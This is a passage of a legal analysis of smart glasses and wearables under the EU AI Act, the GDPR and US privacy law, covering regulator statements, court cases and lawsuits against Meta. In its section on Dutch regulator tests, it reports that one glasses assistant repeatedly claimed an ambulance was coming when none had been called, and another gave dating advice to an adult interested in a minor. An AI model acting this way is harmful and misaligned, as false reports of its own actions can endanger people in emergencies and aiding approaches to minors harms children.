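Suppose the employer then asks for an alert when the driver is angry, because angry drivers crash more often. Anger is an emotion, so the ban applies unless the safety exception covers the alert. An alert that only the driver receives, and that the employer can show prevents accidents, might qualify, and would then be high-risk. A weekly anger report to the driver's manager would be much harder to defend. If the employer uses either band to assess how well the driver works, the separate rules on evaluating workers also apply.

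Under the 2025 guidelines, a school is banned from using watches to estimate whether pupils are bored or paying attention, even if a pupil or parent consents. The ban does not apply if a parent buys the same watch and looks at the scores at home, although the watch would be high-risk under the draft. The ban still applies if a school requires pupils to use such a watch or app at home.

A watch that warns a teacher of a pupil's epileptic seizure detects a physical event, so it does not need an exception. A watch that a doctor prescribes to help an autistic pupil manage distress infers an emotion and would have to rely on the medical exception.

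### Sensitive traits, scraped faces and police

The Act has separate rules for biometric categorisation, which means using AI to assign people to groups by their bodies or behaviour. It bans systems that do this to infer a person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, trade union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. A video platform that used first-person clips to sort wearers by race would therefore break the law, even if the software was often wrong.

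Health and ethnic origin are not on that list, although the law does not make clear how ethnic origin differs from race. AI that infers either from biometric data in order to sort people is high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system that assigns patients to stages of a disease based on the way they walk. A model that sorted watch wearers by whether they were probably pregnant would seem to be high-risk too. The definition excludes features that are purely ancillary to another service and technically necessary for it, but a pregnancy flag for advertisers meets neither condition.

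Age and sex are not sensitive traits in this sense. An AI system that infers them from someone's pulse or walk is not high-risk on that basis, and the Act requires only a notice. The Google and Apple studies inferred sex and age far more reliably than smoking or pregnancy, so the Act regulates the most reliable of these inferences least. This is defensible because people can usually see a stranger's sex and approximate age, but an advertiser who has only the data cannot see either.

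The Act also bans AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. This addresses the most dangerous part of the Harvard students' demonstration, the very large gallery of strangers' faces. But the ban lists only those two sources, so a company that collected faces through its customers' glasses would not obviously break it, though it would face serious problems under data-protection law.

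Police may not use AI to identify people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible places. The ban does not distinguish between fixed cameras and cameras on an officer's glasses. Police may still use such AI to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law has to permit this use, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve it beforehand.

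Identifying people later from recorded video is high-risk. Police generally have to request authorisation within 48 hours of starting to search recordings for a particular suspect. The draft also considers a police body camera high-risk if it flags "aggressive posture" from how someone stands or moves, because it infers anger. Police do not have to give notice where the law permits them to use such systems to investigate crime, subject to safeguards.

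### The gap for private wearers

Most people who wear smart glasses are neither employers nor police. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity, so private wearers have none of a deployer's duties.

If a man on a first date wore glasses that inferred that the woman opposite him was bored, he would not have to tell her they were doing so. From December 2027, the maker would have to meet the high-risk rules, which might make the software more accurate but would not inform her that it was in use. If the company that runs the cloud service counts as a deployer, it would have to notify her, but it has no obvious way to reach a stranger in a restaurant. The same inference would be illegal if he were interviewing her for a job.

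The Act leaves a similar gap for face recognition. The draft treats a system as remote biometric identification if its purpose is to identify people, it does so without their active involvement and it compares them with a reference database. Glasses that name passers-by appear to meet all three conditions, even if the database contains only the wearer's 500 contacts. Meta's NameTag would then be high-risk under the Act but not banned, because the ban on live identification covers only law enforcement.

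There are good reasons not to regulate private wearers like companies. Few people could carry out a deployer's duties, and a blind person shouldn't have to take them on to find out which friend has just sat down. But when wearers don't have these duties, bystanders depend almost entirely on how the maker designs the product, and the Act does not require the maker to ask bystanders for permission.

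## Who must protect bystanders under data-protection law?

Under the GDPR, duties towards bystanders fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use personal data. Any recording in which someone is recognisable contains personal data. The controller needs a legal basis for using that data, such as the person's consent, and must tell the person about the use. A company keeps these duties even when its customers are private individuals. The customers often have none, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. Much of the legal argument over smart glasses in Europe is about what this household exemption covers.

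### One clip from a café

Suppose a woman wearing camera glasses films her friend blowing out birthday candles in a café. A man at the next table is recognisable in the 20-second clip, and the microphones pick up some of what he says. He hasn't noticed the glasses. The table shows how the GDPR would most likely apply to four things she might do.

| What she does | Household exemption for her | Controller | Possible legal basis | How the man could find out |
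|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the clip | Probably applies | None | None needed | She tells him out of courtesy |
| Sends it to her friend | Probably applies if nobody else receives it | None for her part | None needed for her part | She tells him out of courtesy |
| Posts it on a public account | Does not apply | She is, and the platform may be too | His consent; more rarely, legitimate interest or journalism | She tells him before filming and asks before posting |
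| Sends it to an AI assistant | May apply, but probably not if the company trains on it | The AI provider, and perhaps she is too | Legitimate interest for answering her; very hard to find one for training | A signal from the glasses, or she tells him |

### Keeping the clip or sending it to a friend

The EU's national regulators gave their first joint view in the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses*, adopted on 13 October 2026. They treat sharing a clip with only a relative or friend as a household activity. Keeping a clip to oneself should qualify too. They add that the household exemption is narrow and depends on the circumstances.

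The EDPB's press release is less clear than the statement. The statement considers who receives the clip, while the press release refers to videos "of family members or friends", and a man at the next table is neither. The statement is the better guide because it is the text the regulators adopted. A rule based on who appears in the picture would also make anyone who photographs a friend in a busy place a controller.

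The EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view of the household exemption in a 2014 case about a fixed camera. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had installed the camera after attacks on his family and house. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite, and the footage helped police identify two suspects. The court held that the exemption did not apply because the camera covered public space. It also accepted that protecting his family and property could be a legitimate interest, so losing the exemption did not automatically make the filming illegal.

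The EDPB cites *Ryneš* only as a reason to interpret the exemption narrowly. A literal reading of the case would remove the exemption from almost any filming outside the home. However, the camera in *Ryneš* ran continuously to record whoever came past, while the birthday clip is short and its subject is a friend.

Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, whose investigators took the Ray-Ban Meta apart, goes further than the EDPB. According to PPC Land, the commissioner believes the exemption does not cover recordings that foreseeably disadvantage other people, such as covert ones. The commissioner compares a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers to someone operating a body camera. According to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), wearers will "generally" not be allowed to record people other than their close family and friends.

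The Dutch authority, the AP, also seems stricter than the EDPB. According to Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026), the AP says that exceptions sometimes apply to personal use, but that the privacy rules apply once someone shares the images or makes them public. The EDPB distinguishes between sending a clip to one friend and posting it to thousands of followers, but the report doesn't.

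The exemption seems reasonably likely to cover the birthday clip. It is much less likely to cover a clip that the woman secretly filmed of the man, even if she never showed it to anyone. Other laws may apply in either case. In Germany, for example, recording a private conversation without permission can be a crime.

### Posting it publicly

The law is much clearer once the woman posts the clip on a public account. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer whose web pages about her colleagues mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. The court held that publishing personal data to an indefinite number of people on the internet is not a household activity, and that the foot injury was health data, which gets extra protection.

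In 2019 the court applied the same rule to video. Sergejs Buivids had filmed Latvian police officers taking his statement at a police station and posted the video on YouTube. The court ruled that the household exemption did not cover him, but left open whether the filming counted as journalism, for which the law allows exceptions. A wearer who posts footage of police misconduct may therefore have a defence that the woman in the café lacks.

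The EDPB gives the examples of sharing with one friend and posting on a public account, and leaves the cases in between to individual assessment. A private account with 800 followers is one of those cases, because its audience is limited but few people have 800 close friends.

As a controller, the woman would need a legal basis, the most obvious being consent. The man would have to agree freely and clearly, knowing what she planned to do with the clip. Continuing to drink his coffee near a blinking light would not count as consent. CNIL advises wearers to get explicit consent from bystanders before publishing their images.

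The alternative to consent is legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out its three conditions. The controller must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the other person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. Sharing footage of a birthday is a legitimate interest. But the woman could crop or blur the man and mute his voice, so she would probably fail the second condition. The Hamburg report concludes that the third will favour the bystander in most everyday situations, because the glasses give so little warning.

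### When must the man be told?

A 2025 Court of Justice ruling (case C-422/24) makes it harder for a controller to delay informing the people it records. The case concerned ticket inspectors in Stockholm who wore body cameras. Sweden's privacy authority had fined the transport company, partly because it had not properly informed passengers.

The dispute was over which of two GDPR articles applied. Article 13 covers data collected from the person concerned, whom the controller must inform at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data obtained from elsewhere. It generally gives the controller up to a month to inform people, and excuses the controller if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The court held that Article 13 applied, because the camera took the data directly from the passengers, even though they did nothing to provide it. The controller can give the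 most important facts first, for example on a sign, and the rest elsewhere.

For smart glasses, this means the person being filmed should learn at the time who is filming and why. PPC Land reports that the Hamburg investigators relied on the ruling when they found the capture light inadequate. Even a very bright light doesn't reveal the wearer's name or purpose. In a café, the woman could meet most of this requirement by telling the man she was filming for her Instagram account and asking whether he minded, but she couldn't do that with everyone on a crowded street.

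It is less certain which article applies to a company that receives the picture from the glasses. Meta could argue that it gets the picture from the wearer, so Article 14 and its exceptions apply. But Meta designed the camera and the assistant to send it such pictures, so it arguably collects the data from the man as directly as the transport company did.

### Asking the assistant

If a wearer asks smart glasses to translate a menu, the picture sent to the AI provider may include a bystander. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers the wearer exempt from data-protection law when the translation is for personal use in a private context, but it does not exempt the company. In its view, a provider is a controller if it analyses a picture with other people in it to answer a question about the surroundings. The provider may share that role with the maker of the glasses if the two decide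 together how to use the data.

The provider can make a reasonable case for legitimate interest if it uses the picture only to produce the translation and then deletes it. Keeping the picture after that is harder to justify because the translation no longer depends on it.

Blind and partially sighted wearers have a stronger case. The Hamburg report accepts that their need to find their way, identify objects and take part in social life may outweigh a bystander's interests. It notes that a cane, guide dog or armband often makes these wearers recognisable. But the report doesn't give them a general exception, so each use still needs its own assessment, which is a heavy demand for everyday tasks such as finding a door.

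Training an AI model on the picture is a separate purpose, and the company needs a separate justification for it. Meta trains on European users' interactions with its assistant unless they object. According to PPC Land, this began in May 2025, but Sunglass Hut's guide for shop staff gives a date a year later. The Hamburg report concludes that the wearer loses the household exemption when this training is on, because the data leaves their private life and is used for a company's own project. The wearer and Meta then become joint controllers.

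This would make a private person share legal responsibility with Meta because of a default setting. The report relies partly on *Fashion ID*, a 2019 case about an online clothes shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The Court of Justice held the shop jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, the woman might be responsible for sending the man's picture but not for the training.

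The Hamburg report finds no realistic legal basis for training AI on bystanders' data. Bystanders can't consent to something they don't know about, and the report argues that legitimate interest fails too. It cites an EDPB opinion on AI models (2024) for the risk that a trained model retains personal data and later reproduces it. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, reports that the EDPB, in its October statement, also considers legitimate interest "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training.

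A court decision supports Meta, though on different facts. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop the company from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, finding that it had a legitimate interest. The Hamburg data-protection commissioner answers that those people had accounts, had made the posts public themselves and could opt out after an information campaign. None of this applies to a bystander in a café, who may not even use Meta's services.

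Meta could also argue that blurred pictures are no longer personal data. That argument holds only if nobody in them is identifiable, and the reviewers in Nairobi said the blurring sometimes failed. The company would still need a legal basis for handling the pictures before blurring them.

### When a face becomes biometric data

Under the GDPR, a photo of a face becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can identify the person. Article 9 then prohibits using it to identify the person, with exceptions that include explicit consent but not a legitimate interest.

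Software that only detects that a face is present does not process the image to identify anyone. The Hamburg investigators found that Meta's system placed a masking circle over faces in some images before storing them, which requires finding a face but not knowing whose it is. They also found empty database tables in the app with names such as "face_group". The purpose of comparing a face template with a gallery of named people, by contrast, is identification.

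This creates a problem for glasses that recognise only the wearer's friends. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices, finalised in 2020, give the example of a hotel whose cameras recognise VIP guests. The VIPs have agreed, but the system has to scan every other guest to find them, so the hotel needs everyone's explicit consent. Meta's planned NameTag feature would scan strangers for the same reason.

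The Hamburg report concludes that both the wearer and Meta would face Article 9's strict requirements if Meta switched on face recognition. A wearer who used it only to greet friends might claim the household exemption, but Article 9 would still apply to any controller behind the feature. If all the matching happened on the wearer's phone, Meta could argue that it never processed the faces. Matching on the phone would be better for privacy than matching on a server, but it could leave the bystander with nobody to complain to.

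### What the EDPB expects of companies

The EDPB's main message to makers and AI providers is that those who are controllers should not rely on wearers to fulfil the company's duties. Terms of use that tell customers to warn people nearby are therefore not enough. This is sensible, because only the company knows what it does with the images and only it can build a warning into the glasses.

The conflict with current products is greatest when the wearer uses the AI assistant. On newer Meta glasses, the capture light stays off when the wearer asks the assistant a question, so bystanders get no signal, even though the EDPB regards the AI provider as a controller in that situation.

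The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, suggests warning people with bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs, and wants warnings to be "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date". Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents to the industry association's survey considered clearly visible marking of recordings important. Bitkom wants better design and public education instead of product bans, and asks regulators to consider accessibility. It also argues that the law should distinguish cameras that make recordings from those that process an image briefly to perform a function.

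That distinction helps in judging how much harm a function does, but it doesn't exempt the function from the GDPR, which covers collecting and analysing personal data as well as storing it.

The EDPB's statement is not binding, and the EDPB describes its contents as preliminary. Rijo notes that it is eight pages long, names no manufacturer and comes without a public consultation. The national regulators who adopted the statement can't fine a company for breaching it, but they can issue fines under the GDPR, and the statement shows how they are likely to read that law.

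### What regulators have done

Ireland's Data Protection Commission normally leads EU investigations into Meta because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. Authorities elsewhere can publish tests, warn the public and take urgent temporary measures, but they generally can't fine Meta on their own for a practice that affects the whole EU. This helps explain why the toughest findings about the glasses have so far led to reports and advice.

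The Irish regulator examined the first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021, after Italy's authority raised concerns. It asked Facebook to demonstrate that the light worked and to run an information campaign. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recognises a similar exemption for domestic purposes. CNIL reports that in 2024 the ICO's sandbox, a free service that helps developers design new products lawfully, accepted an augmented-reality smart-glasses app that reminds people of tasks and helps them remember things around the house.

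The Dutch AP gave consumers the bluntest advice on 19 November 2026, when it told them not to buy AI camera glasses after examining six models sold in the Netherlands. The tests concerned the wearer's safety as much as bystanders' privacy. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) reports that when a tester asked one pair for help with a simulated resuscitation, it answered several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. Another pair gave dating advice to an adult who said he was interested in a minor.

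The AP did not name the models because it had tested only a sample. This is fair to the makers, but buyers cannot tell which glasses gave the dangerous answer. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) specifies that the advice covers buying the glasses for general use, which seems to allow an exception for people who need them as an aid.

The AP has also urged cafés and festivals to ban the glasses in their house rules, but does not consider an outright ban the solution. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom criticised the AP for leaving the glasses on sale despite the safety risks (*Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt*, 2026). The criticism has some force, since the AP says that using the glasses to film bystanders is almost always illegal, but a sales ban would also take them away from people who use them lawfully.

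### The Amsterdam case

Three Dutch organisations, the consumer association Consumentenbond and the foundations Offlimits and The Firewall, are asking a court to take action against Meta that the AP has not taken. They argued their case in Amsterdam on 26 November. Soares reports that a ruling is expected by 24 December. The court had not ruled by 5 December.

Offlimits and The Firewall want Meta to stop selling its AI glasses for as long as wearers can use them to record secretly, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor rechter* (2026). They also want changes to glasses already sold and a ban on training AI with recordings of people in the Netherlands. They argue that the recording light is not always visible and that wearers can film people covertly in intimate situations. They also rely on Dutch criminal laws against filming people without their consent, according to Darroch's *Privacy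 campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (2026).

Meta replied that it did not design the glasses for secret filming, that it is not responsible for misuse, and that a ban is a matter for politicians or the regulator (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*). The Dutch cabinet had said in September that it saw no reason for a general ban. Meta can present the cabinet's position as a decision by those entitled to make it, while the campaigners can answer that nobody else is going to act.

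The argument about misuse is strongest against the claim over covert filming, since the wearer chooses to film. It is much weaker against the claim over AI training, because the glasses are working as Meta intended when a wearer's question to the assistant sends a stranger's picture to Meta.

The campaigners overstate part of their case. Ordinary clips stay on the wearer's devices unless the wearer shares them or has turned on cloud storage, but The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta*, an opinion piece published on the day of the hearing, claims that Meta immediately takes the images and sound into its cloud. The piece also treats the hidden lens as proof that Meta meant people to film secretly. A simpler explanation is that most people don't want to wear an obvious camera on their face, though in either case the hidden lens deprives bystanders of a warning.

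The organisations chose summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure for urgent provisional orders. A judge in such a case may hesitate to take a product off the market over an unsettled legal question, and could order a narrower change instead. In October the optician chain Hans Anders stopped selling the Ray-Ban Meta in its Dutch and Belgian shops without waiting for the ruling, according to Soares.

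### The German cases

HateAid's criminal complaint, filed in August 2026, relies on a product law instead of the GDPR. Section 8 of Germany's Telecommunications and Digital Services Data Protection Act (TDDDG) bans the sale of devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for secretly filming or listening to people. Violators can face a fine or up to two years in prison, and their profits can be confiscated, according to Notebookcheck.

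HateAid (2026) directed the complaint at the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers: Fielmann, Apollo-Optik, Mister Spex and MediaMarkt. It argues that the Wayfarer is one of the best-selling sunglasses designs ever, so people can hardly tell the camera version from the ordinary one.

The Federal Network Agency, which enforces section 8, disagrees. Nicolaus reports that the agency sees no grounds for a ban at present because it considers the light recognisable. Meta's argument in Amsterdam that the glasses are not designed for secret filming would also help Meta here, since the law covers only devices with that purpose. The prosecutors in Frankfurt can reach their own conclusion. If they agreed with HateAid, the retailers' managers could also face prosecution, which would be much more serious than a warning from a privacy regulator.

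On 24 November, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law, Soares reports. It also began separate proceedings against Meta over advertising it considers misleading. If regulators hold wearers legally responsible for what ordinary use of the glasses records, buyers have good reason to want a warning before they pay, even though a seller could object that phones are sold without one.

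Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common EU position on smart glasses. European Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen replied that benefits for medicine and disabled people do not exempt the devices from EU law, but expressed confidence in the existing rules.

### How EU reform could change AI training

Some of those rules may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package of digital reforms. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. The two positions differ on what happens when someone objects to a company's use of their data for AI.

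| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest as a basis for AI training | Possible, but the GDPR does not mention AI training | Recognised explicitly | Recognised explicitly |
| Right to object | The person gives reasons based on their own situation; the company may continue if it has compelling grounds that outweigh them | Unconditional: the company must stop | As today, under Article 21 |

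Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that the Council's text would reduce people's control, because they would have to justify their objections and companies could continue anyway. That is true compared with the Commission's proposal, but the Council's text would leave the present right to object roughly as it is and give companies a more secure legal basis than they have now.

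If the law said that AI training can be a legitimate interest, a company would still have to show that it needed the picture of the man in the café and that his interests didn't outweigh its own. But it would no longer have to argue that AI training can qualify, and a court might give that interest more weight once legislators had endorsed it.

Even an unconditional right to object would do little for a bystander. He would first have to know that the glasses had captured him, as HateAid's managing director, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, points out. Meta would then have to find him among millions of pictures that don't carry his name. The most obvious way would be to make a template of his face and search for it, but that is biometric processing, which he probably wants to avoid. According to the Hamburg report, Meta's objection process for people who are not its users is also more cumbersome than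 the wearer's opt-out and does not apply to past data.

The right would be more useful to wearers, who have accounts that Meta can link to their recordings. Neither version is law yet, because the Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text.

### How Japan compares

Japan's privacy regulator also treats camera images as personal information if they can identify someone. CNIL's G7 compendium describes the regulator's rules for advertising screens with built-in cameras. A business that estimates a passer-by's age or sex from their face to choose an advert must specify that purpose and either notify people of it or publish it, even if the business deletes the image immediately. Because the rules focus on businesses, they would apply more easily to a glasses maker than to someone filming a birthday.

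Japanese courts tend to dismiss complaints about fixed surveillance cameras unless someone installed the camera to track and film a particular person. Under that approach, the man in the café would probably have little chance of winning a complaint about one clip that caught him by accident. In the EU, he could complain as soon as the woman posted it, whether or not she meant to film him.

The result in Japan could be different if a wearer used smart glasses to track someone. The compendium suggests that combining the glasses with AI, face recognition and location data would allow mobile tracking, and that a court might award damages for this or order the wearer to stop. It draws on a 2017 Supreme Court ruling that police need a warrant to attach a GPS tracker, because the tracker monitors a person's movements continuously. That case concerned police powers, so applying it to private wearers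 is a prediction that Japanese courts have not yet tested.

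## What does United States law cover?

If the woman in the café had filmed her friend's birthday in Chicago or Houston, no general data-protection law would have applied to the clip. The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Separate laws cover recorded conversations, intimate images, face scans and health data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The man at the next table may therefore have strong rights against a company that scans his face, but almost none against the wearer who posts the clip.

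States have been filling part of the gap. In May 2026, Louisiana became the 22nd state to enact a comprehensive consumer privacy law, and the third that year after Oklahoma and Alabama (Lee, Loring and colleagues, 2026, *Louisiana Becomes the Twenty-Second Privacy State*). Most of these laws require companies to get consent before using health data, or biometric data that identifies someone. The laws apply to businesses, not to private individuals who wear the devices, and people generally can't sue under them, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general.

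### Pictures, sound and intimate images

Americans may generally film whatever they can see from a place where they are allowed to be. A café owner can ban cameras, but a customer who films there anyway usually breaks no privacy law and can post the clip without asking anyone. Someone filmed in the background might have a claim if the customer used their face in an advertisement, but not just for appearing in the clip.

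The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict filming. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question recognise a right to record police in public. Reason's *Bill Introduced in Congress To Codify the First Amendment Right To Film* (2026) describes a bill that would let people sue federal officers who stop them from filming. The bill would help someone filming an arrest with a wearable camera as much as someone using a phone.

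The law restricts sound recording more than silent video. Federal wiretap law lets someone record a private conversation if one participant agrees, and the wearer can be that participant. About a dozen states, including California, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone's consent, so adding sound to an otherwise lawful video can be a crime there. In California, people can also claim $5,000 per violation if someone illegally records their confidential conversations.

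Café talk that other customers can easily hear probably isn't private in this sense, but a conversation in a closed office probably is. This is a serious problem for wearers of recording pendants, who would have to get consent from each new person who joined a private conversation.

These laws are poorly suited to recordings that nobody chose to make. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in October, owners of Meta's glasses complained that the devices had begun recording conversations without consent after a software update. Meta said it had fixed the problem but did not explain the cause. A recording that no participant agreed to does not meet even the one-party consent rule. But wiretap laws mostly punish intentional recording, and a software fault may not count as intentional.

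State voyeurism laws generally ban secretly filming people who are undressed or having sex where they expect privacy. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

These laws do little for a fully dressed woman filmed by a stranger. *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) describes men who wore Meta's glasses into massage parlours across the country, asked the workers for sex and posted the videos on Instagram, some on accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. A worker might have a legal claim over the audio in a state that requires everyone in a conversation to consent to its recording, but in most other states the man's own consent would be enough.

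### Face scans in three states

Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws specifically on biometric data. None of them covers ordinary photographs, but they differ on whether a template made from a photograph counts as biometric data.

| | Illinois (2008) | Texas (2009) | Washington (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A scan of face geometry, among other identifiers | A record of face geometry, among other identifiers | Unique biological patterns used to identify someone, but not data generated from a photo or video |
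| What the collector must do | Give written notice and get a written release, which can be electronic | Inform the person and get consent before capture for a commercial purpose | Give notice, get consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use, before adding the person to a database |
| Who can sue | The person scanned | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| What it can cost | $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $7,500 per violation |

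Illinois's law is the most powerful for individuals because, under a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court, they can sue without proving that a scan harmed them. If a company negligently scanned 1,000 people in Chicago without permission, they could claim $1,000 each, or $1 million in total. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted only once.

Texas could seek up to $25 million for the same 1,000 people, but only its attorney general could bring the case. Washington's 2017 law would probably not help them, because glasses make their templates from pictures.

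### Who collects the scan?

When a wearer looks at a stranger and a company's model computes a face template, either the wearer or the company could count as the collector. Illinois's law covers individuals as well as companies and has no household exemption. As written, it might require a wearer who scanned passers-by to get a written release from each of them. But a court could decide that the wearer never obtained the template if the app kept it hidden. Texas's law covers only commercial purposes, so it should not apply to someone who only wants to greet friends, but the company could still be liable.

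A company that computes templates on its own servers clearly obtains them. A company whose model runs on the wearer's phone has a better defence. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected claims over Apple's fingerprint and face unlocking because the data stayed on devices that the users controlled. But those users had chosen to scan themselves, while a stranger in front of a pair of glasses hasn't chosen to be scanned and doesn't control the phone.

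*Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) is closer to the stranger's situation. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him, and Facebook had turned his face into a list of numbers to compare with its users' templates. A federal appeals court accepted that Illinois's law can protect people with no account, but ruled for Meta because the evidence showed those numbers could not identify him.

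By that reasoning, glasses that scanned a stranger, found no match and deleted the result might not break Illinois law. That defence would be much weaker for the unreleased NameTag code, which saved unmatched faces and their templates. Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law.

Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026) notes that Google and Apple have also signalled plans for AI eyewear, which gives states more reason to settle these questions.

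### The Texas inquiry

On 20 May 2026 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal order for information. Biometric Update reports that the inquiry concerns whether Meta's glasses unlawfully record people or collect their biometric data, and whether the company's privacy claims match what the product does. Paxton also cited the easily hidden light and the contractors who viewed customers' footage.

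Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton has already obtained large privacy settlements from Meta and Google. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the capture of millions of people's biometric data without the required consent. In 2025, Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion over claims about biometric data, location tracking and private browsing.

The biometric case against the glasses looks harder to prove than the earlier Meta case, which concerned face recognition that Facebook had used. Meta has not released that feature for its glasses. Software that finds a face in order to blur it may never record the face's geometry. Texas also amended its biometric law, effective January 2026, to exempt much AI development and training unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person.

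A deception claim may be more promising, because Texas would only have to show that Meta misled customers about what happens to their pictures. Meta can point to its guidance that wearers should stop recording when asked and turn the glasses off in places such as locker rooms, doctors' offices and schools. But that guidance covers the wearer's behaviour and includes little about what contractors may see.

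Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Attorney General investigation into Meta over alleged violations of privacy protections* (2026) lists the inquiry as under deliberation and has no entry after May. Paxton does not appear to have sued over the glasses since then.

### The class action over human review

Wearers of Meta's glasses sued the company in March 2026, soon after Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Nairobi were viewing intimate footage. On 31 August their lawyers expanded the case to cover bystanders, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). More than 70 people are suing, according to Cole.

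The case relies heavily on Meta's claim that the glasses were "built with privacy at their core". This argument suits wearers better than bystanders, because wearers can say they believed the claim and paid for a product that didn't live up to it. One contractor described a man who left his glasses on a bedside table, where they filmed his wife changing her clothes. She may have suffered more than he did, but she might never have seen the advertising.

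A 230-page class action complaint over Meta's smart glasses combines wiretap claims with the argument that the product is defective (Sellers, 2026, *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*). The wiretap claims should help bystanders most, because they depend on whose conversation was recorded rather than who bought the device.

Meta's terms of use could also affect wearers and bystanders differently. In a separate case about Facebook users' voices, a California federal judge said the company's terms would be "controlling", according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*. If the glasses case went the same way, wearers who had accepted terms that disclosed human review could struggle to win their claims, whereas bystanders never accepted any terms.

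The News International notes that courts have been cautious about privacy claims from people who neither bought nor used a product. In October, the bystander class in the consolidated case was still only proposed, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*.

### Letters to regulators and to Meta

In February, EPIC asked the FTC to investigate Meta's face-recognition plan and also wrote to enforcers in nine states, including California, Colorado and New Jersey. In its letter to Colorado, EPIC argues that NameTag would be an unfair and deceptive practice and would give countless others the means to engage in such practices. EPIC also doubts that Meta could meet Colorado's requirement to get opt-in consent for using biometric data.

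These theories are plausible, but regulators usually find it easier to act against a released product than a planned one. Meta removed the code from its app in June, and neither the FTC nor the nine states appear to have announced a case over it. A 2019 FTC order already requires Meta to get users' express consent before creating new face templates of them. Because the order applies to users, it offers little protection to a passer-by with no account.

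Senators have sent Meta two letters. In the first, which Senator Markey's office published in March, they asked how Meta would get consent from every bystander, how long it would keep their biometric data, and whether it would share any of that data with law enforcement. They requested answers by 6 April.

In late October Markey and Ron Wyden wrote again, this time about intimate footage. They asked whether Meta had specifically assessed the risk of voyeurism, which images it trains AI on, and whether people caught on camera can have their data deleted. The senators accept human review when it is needed to provide a service that the person in the picture knowingly requested, but they object to showing "unsuspecting individuals' intimate moments" to strangers for AI training. The distinction is sensible, but even a knowing request comes from the wearer, and other people may be in the picture.

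Meta had until 25 November to reply, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks from AI camera* (Mangalam, 2026). No reply to either letter appears to be public, and a letter from individual senators doesn't compel one. Meta has meanwhile addressed some of the criticism. It ended the contract in Nairobi and blocked recording when something covers the light. According to Yildirim, it also said in July that Instagram would ban users who post smart-glasses videos of themselves harassing people. A ban could deny these users their audience, but only after someone has spotted the videos.

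### Pulse, sleep and cycle data

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health-privacy law, binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle data for them. A company that sells a smart ring directly to the public is usually none of these, so HIPAA usually does not cover the data the ring collects, although many people assume the law protects anything medical.

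Suppose a woman's ring tracks her temperature and pulse to predict her periods. HIPAA does not cover the maker's copy of those readings. If she gives her doctor a printout, HIPAA covers the doctor's copy but not the maker's. If a clinic supplied the ring and the maker processed the readings on the clinic's behalf, HIPAA would bind the maker too.

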